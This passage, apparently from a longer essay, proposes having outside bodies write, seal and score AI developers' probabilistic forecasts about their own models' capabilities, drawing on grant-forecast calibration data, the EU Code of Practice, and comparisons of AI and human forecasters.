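None of the judgements described so far came with a public probability, though outsiders have given a few probabilities on related questions. In 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper on tests for dangerous capabilities that included predictions by outside forecasters. Forecasts of test results are easier to check because the test score settles them, and nobody has to decide what counts as dangerous. But even an accurate forecast of a test result can mislead people about the danger, since AI matched top virologists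 on a written test but gave novices no clear help in the laboratory.

FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, a page that looks machine-written, gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will make such a determination before 21 May 2027. The question resolves "yes" if Anthropic publicly states that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds, for weapons, cyberattacks or automated research, or activates the safeguards that go with one. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.05 for a "yes" and 0.61 for a "no".

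These rules are clear enough to show that Anthropic's announcement of 10 November didn't settle the question, because it described the company's overall progress and named no model. FutureSearch thinks the most likely outcome is that Anthropic will activate new safeguards and describe them in a Risk Report. The next report is due around February 2027. Anthropic's published plans already include comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development by 1 January.

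The main reasons given for a possible "no" have little to do with what the models can do. As a newly listed company, Anthropic may be wary of formal declarations, or it may describe its new safeguards as a routine policy update. It could also delay the report or rename its thresholds. The 78% is therefore mostly a forecast of what Anthropic will choose to publish, and Anthropic could change the outcome without any change in how dangerous its models are.

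## What external scoring of developers would require

Scoring a developer's judgement about its own model requires someone at the company to state a probability. Some organisations already ask their staff to do this for their own work. At Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, employees who recommend a grant can add forecasts about it, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in two more European countries by a given date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined the record of these forecasts up to March 2022.

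### A funder's forecasts about its own grants

Staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 743 of those true or false:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
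| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The staff were fairly well calibrated except in their highest-probability forecasts, where only five of eight events happened. If each of those events had an independent 95% chance, five or fewer would happen about 0.6% of the time. Since this is the worst of ten groups, the chance of seeing at least one result this bad is closer to 6%.

The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. Discrimination was only 0.037, which implies a calibration error of about 0.004 under Murphy's decomposition of the score. Staff usually wrote their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can become calibrated by reflecting on how little they know, but need to research a question to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

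The main weakness is that the person who wrote a forecast usually also judged whether it came true. Without noticing, she might choose easy events or give herself the benefit of the doubt when an outcome was ambiguous. Staff had also not yet scored 487 of the forecasts that were due, mainly because they waited until a grant came up for renewal. They had marked another 115 "not assessed", in some cases because the wording was too vague. The calibration figures therefore leave out 45% of the forecasts that had come due, and those may differ from the rest.

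A company that forecasts the dangers of its own products has stronger reasons to be lenient with itself than a grant-maker does. Its record would persuade outsiders only if someone else wrote the questions and judged the outcomes.

### A scoring scheme, step by step

The closest published proposal is in Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. He suggests that a regulator look at the tests a developer has run on a model and then design further tests of the same kind. The regulator would describe the new tests to the developer but prevent it from running them. The developer would predict whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator would compare the predictions with the results. A developer that did little better than chance might have to test its model more thoroughly before releasing it.

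Yes/no predictions don't show how sure the developer was, and a developer can look skilled by always predicting the more common outcome, a problem Finley's tornado forecasts exposed. In the scheme outlined here, developers would give probabilities instead. The scheme also adds a register of sealed forecasts and a fixed date for publishing them, neither of which is in Chan's proposal.

An outside body would first write the questions, perhaps eight for each new model. One might ask whether the model will solve at least 60% of the tasks in version 2 of a named computer-security test, with ten attempts at each, when an evaluator runs the test before 1 March. The questions need this much detail. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of public evidence on AI progress, found that testing methods changed over time and that scores on different versions of a benchmark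 were not always comparable. Developers' safety policies are even harder to turn into questions. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts* describes an attempt to forecast whether companies would honour their commitments, which was difficult because many of the commitments were vague. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, described safeguards that "may" apply.

Staff then give their probabilities privately, before training ends or anyone runs the test. They can enter any number, unlike respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey, whose lowest option covered everything below 50%. The company also files an official forecast, because the public needs to know how far to trust the company's statements.

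Others have already proposed early forecasts of this kind. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues that developers should tell outsiders how capable they expect a model to be and whether they expect it to cross a risk threshold. Outsiders could then compare those expectations with the computing power the developer planned to use. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that companies run their tests on smaller models and use the results to forecast how larger ones will do. A stricter proposal, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, would require developers to predict a model's outputs on new prompts, within some tolerance, before deploying it.

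Next, the register stores the forecasts with the date and time. A company that doesn't want even the register to read them can submit a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. When the company later publishes the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nothing has changed. The file should contain a long random string. Otherwise, an outsider could find the forecast by calculating the fingerprint for every whole percentage from 0 to 100. The register must accept only one forecast from each person for each question, or people could submit several and later publish only the best.

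An independent evaluator then runs the tests and settles the questions by the written rules. If the company cancels a model, the evaluator can void the questions about it, but should publish how many were voided and why, since a company might cancel a test if it expected the result to prove its forecasters wrong. Evaluators who already work with developers could do this job, as could any auditors the law requires developers to hire. Their contracts or the law would need to assign it to them explicitly, because an evaluator can test a model thoroughly without learning what the company expected.

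Perhaps six months after the model's release, the outside body publishes all the questions, forecasts, outcomes and scores.

### What already exists

Researchers have tried something similar on a small scale. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method for predicting when a model will acquire an ability during training. They developed the method on 30 training runs, then fixed it before testing it once on ten new runs with a different set-up. The ability appeared within the forecast range in all ten. The method also gave no false alarms in another 18 runs designed so that the ability could not appear, though that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. The paper also reports the predictions that failed.

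The European Union already asks large developers for one relevant kind of forecast. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must define risk levels and estimate when they will have a model above the highest level any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. They must also send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework containing these estimates within five business days of confirming it, and log later changes, so an outsider holds a dated forecast. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

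The part of the Code that asks for these estimates doesn't say how to settle or score them. Regular reviews cover whether each framework is adequate and whether the company is following it, but the Code's description of them doesn't mention checking old estimates against events. Companies define the risk levels themselves, so a company could change the meaning of its forecast by redefining a level. An outside body could fix this by recording the definition that applied when the company made the estimate.

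METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has a section where companies can put these timelines. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Code's signatories have discussed combining their estimates into a forecast for the whole industry. A combined forecast might well be more accurate than a typical company's, but it wouldn't show which companies to trust unless someone also kept the separate estimates.

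### What forty forecasts would show

Suppose a developer has answered eight questions about each of five models under the scheme. It gave all 40 events a 90% chance, and 32 of them happened. A perfectly calibrated developer would expect 36, and would get 32 or fewer about 4% of the time if the events were independent.

They probably wouldn't be, since one model's results tend to rise or fall together. If the outcomes for each model have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for related questions gives

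40 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 13.

The forty forecasts provide only about as much information as thirteen independent ones. A calibrated forecaster would get ten or fewer of thirteen right about 13% of the time, so the result is no longer strong evidence of overconfidence.

Asking more questions about the same five models could never raise that figure above about 17 independent forecasts. Reliably detecting an error of this size takes about 70, or about 27 models at eight questions each. Combining several companies' records would be quicker, but it would test the industry rather than any one company, and forecasts about rival models that use similar methods may also err in the same direction.

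A comparison with outsiders can be informative sooner. The developer's Brier score in this example is 0.17. Suppose an outside group knew only the size of each model and how much computing power went into it, and gave every event a 70% chance. Its score would also be 0.17, so the developer's inside information would have given it no advantage in accuracy, even though the developer was too confident and the outsiders were too cautious. Chan suggests such a comparison group as one possible standard for judging developers' predictions.

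### AI forecasters as a comparison

Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch's AI system costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, the outside body could get a comparison forecast for every question, provided AI forecasters are accurate enough.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. This means the data could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that accuracy is equal. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. The superforecasters last answered questions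 in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems, and it says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its other objection, that some AI systems on the benchmark could see market prices, is important for scoring developers. An earlier analysis found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A sealed question about an unreleased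 model has no market price to copy, so an AI forecaster might do worse on it than its benchmark score suggests.

Metaculus compares AI systems with people forecasting at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The AI systems had closed most of that gap by spring 2026, when *FutureEval Spring Results* put the professionals' lead at 1.25 points, with a confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the AI systems.

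The choice of AI system still matters. A team of all 274 AI systems in the summer contest lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, and four of the ten professionals ranked above every AI system. AI systems did place first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, but according to Hindustan Times, its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The cup's four-month horizon also means it provides little evidence about forecasts that take years to settle.

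Outside forecasters, human or AI, can extend published trends, but they don't know how an unreleased model's small training runs went, what data it is learning from or whether the developer has just changed its training method. The developer should therefore forecast more accurately than they do. If it does, its lead might come from better information or better judgement. To find out which, the outside body could give a second group of outsiders the same confidential evidence the developer's staff had. If this group did as well as the staff, the staff's lead over the first group probably came from better information.

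Sending confidential evidence to another company's AI service would break the scheme's secrecy, so the outside body would have to run the AI forecaster on its own computers. It should also avoid using a model made by the company it is scoring.

### Which predictions suit scoring

| Developer's prediction | How well scoring fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Well | One model's results are related |
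| Findings after release | Well | They depend on how hard people look |
| Staff productivity | Partly | Measuring it requires a good experiment |
| Launch and research dates | Partly | The company can influence them |
| Catastrophes | Hardly | They are rare, and waiting for one is unacceptable |
| Long-run alignment | Hardly | There is no agreed test or deadline |

A developer might forecast whether testers will get past a model's safeguards within 90 days of its release. The outside body could pay a fixed number of testers to work a fixed number of hours, so that the outcome doesn't depend on how many people try. The results would then be easier to compare across models, though criminals might try harder than the testers.

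Productivity forecasts need a similar arrangement. Developers could forecast whether a planned trial will find that AI cuts the time programmers take by at least 20%, but METR's follow-up showed that such trials have become difficult to run. Forecasts of launch dates are easy to settle but belong in a separate record, like the contractor's forecasts about her own bridge.

A company's good record of forecasting test scores would be only indirect evidence about its forecasts of long-run alignment, meaning whether AI systems will keep acting as their developers intend as they become more capable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts of human-level AI, none of which has yet been settled by the arrival of such a system. A forecaster who is well calibrated on clear, short-term questions can still be badly calibrated on vague,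 distant ones. The short-term questions work like Cooke's seed questions and have the same limitation.

As with the dam, the outside body can sometimes ask about a single step toward a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. For example, it could ask whether an evaluator will find that a model can complete a particular stage of a cyberattack without help.

### Objections from developers and regulators

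Companies will worry that their forecasts would reveal what they are building. If the forecasts stay sealed until the model is released, competitors would learn about the plans only then. Some questions about weapons or security might have to stay secret for longer, but the outside body could still publish the scores and say how many questions it had withheld.

Companies and evaluators should agree on these rules before anyone sees the results. *Total research transparency would be nice* criticizes the current arrangement, in which evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance everything they want to publish. The scheme could instead make publication the default and require the company to justify each omission.

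Legal risk is harder to deal with. If a company files a 5% chance that its model could help someone make a weapon, releases it and is then sued over an attack, the forecast will look damning even if releasing the model was reasonable. Lawyers might therefore ask staff to change their numbers. Anonymity would help individual employees, as it helped Tetlock recruit wary experts, but the company's official forecast can't be anonymous. The EU Code says the AI Office will treat information about companies' future plans as subject to change and keep it confidential under the AI Act. A law could go further and bar the use of filed forecasts in court, but that might also deprive victims of evidence that a company knew about a danger.

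Another objection is that companies would pad their forecasts. They can't choose easy questions if an outside body writes them all, but the scoring rule could still tempt them to exaggerate. Chan points out that a regulator may want to penalise a developer more for underestimating a model's abilities than for overestimating them. Suppose the regulator triples the Brier penalty whenever the event happens. A developer who believes the chance is q then gets the best expected score by reporting

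p = 3q / (1 + 2q).

If a developer believes the probability is 20%, its best report is 43%. Chan suggests also grading the reasons developers give, or looking for consistent overestimates. Regulators could also keep the ordinary Brier score and choose safeguards cautiously, for example by requiring extra ones whenever the forecast is above 5%. But a company that wants to avoid the cost of those safeguards has a reason to report 4%, and a slightly worse Brier score may not deter it, so regulators would also need to consider outsiders' forecasts and test results.

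Developers can also influence the outcomes. A company that has forecast a high test score can train its model specifically for that test. Sealing forecasts solves only the problem of performative forecasts, because the forecasters still know what they predicted. Keeping the forecasters separate from the team that trains the model would help, as would keeping the exact test tasks secret. Chan would consider giving developers only a general description of the tests, but he warns that with too little information, they might be unable to make accurate predictions even about a model they understand well.

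Where more tests can answer a question directly, it would probably be simpler to run them and skip the predictions. But users will put a model in far more situations than anyone can test, and a developer that can't predict the results of new tests probably can't predict what will happen in those situations either.

The final objection is that models may change too quickly for records to build up. *Declare and Justify* (2024) warns that there may not be many generations of models before they become dangerous. The estimate of 27 models in the example above supports this concern. A record belongs to a team and its methods, so it can carry over from one model to the next, but it becomes less relevant when the company adopts a new way of training. Forecasts about small, cheap training runs would accumulate faster, but a team that forecasts those well may not forecast the largest models well.

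A short record can still reveal large calibration errors. If only half of the developer's forty 90% forecasts had come true, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, even if those forecasts carried only as much information as thirteen independent ones. A calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer of thirteen right less than one time in a thousand.
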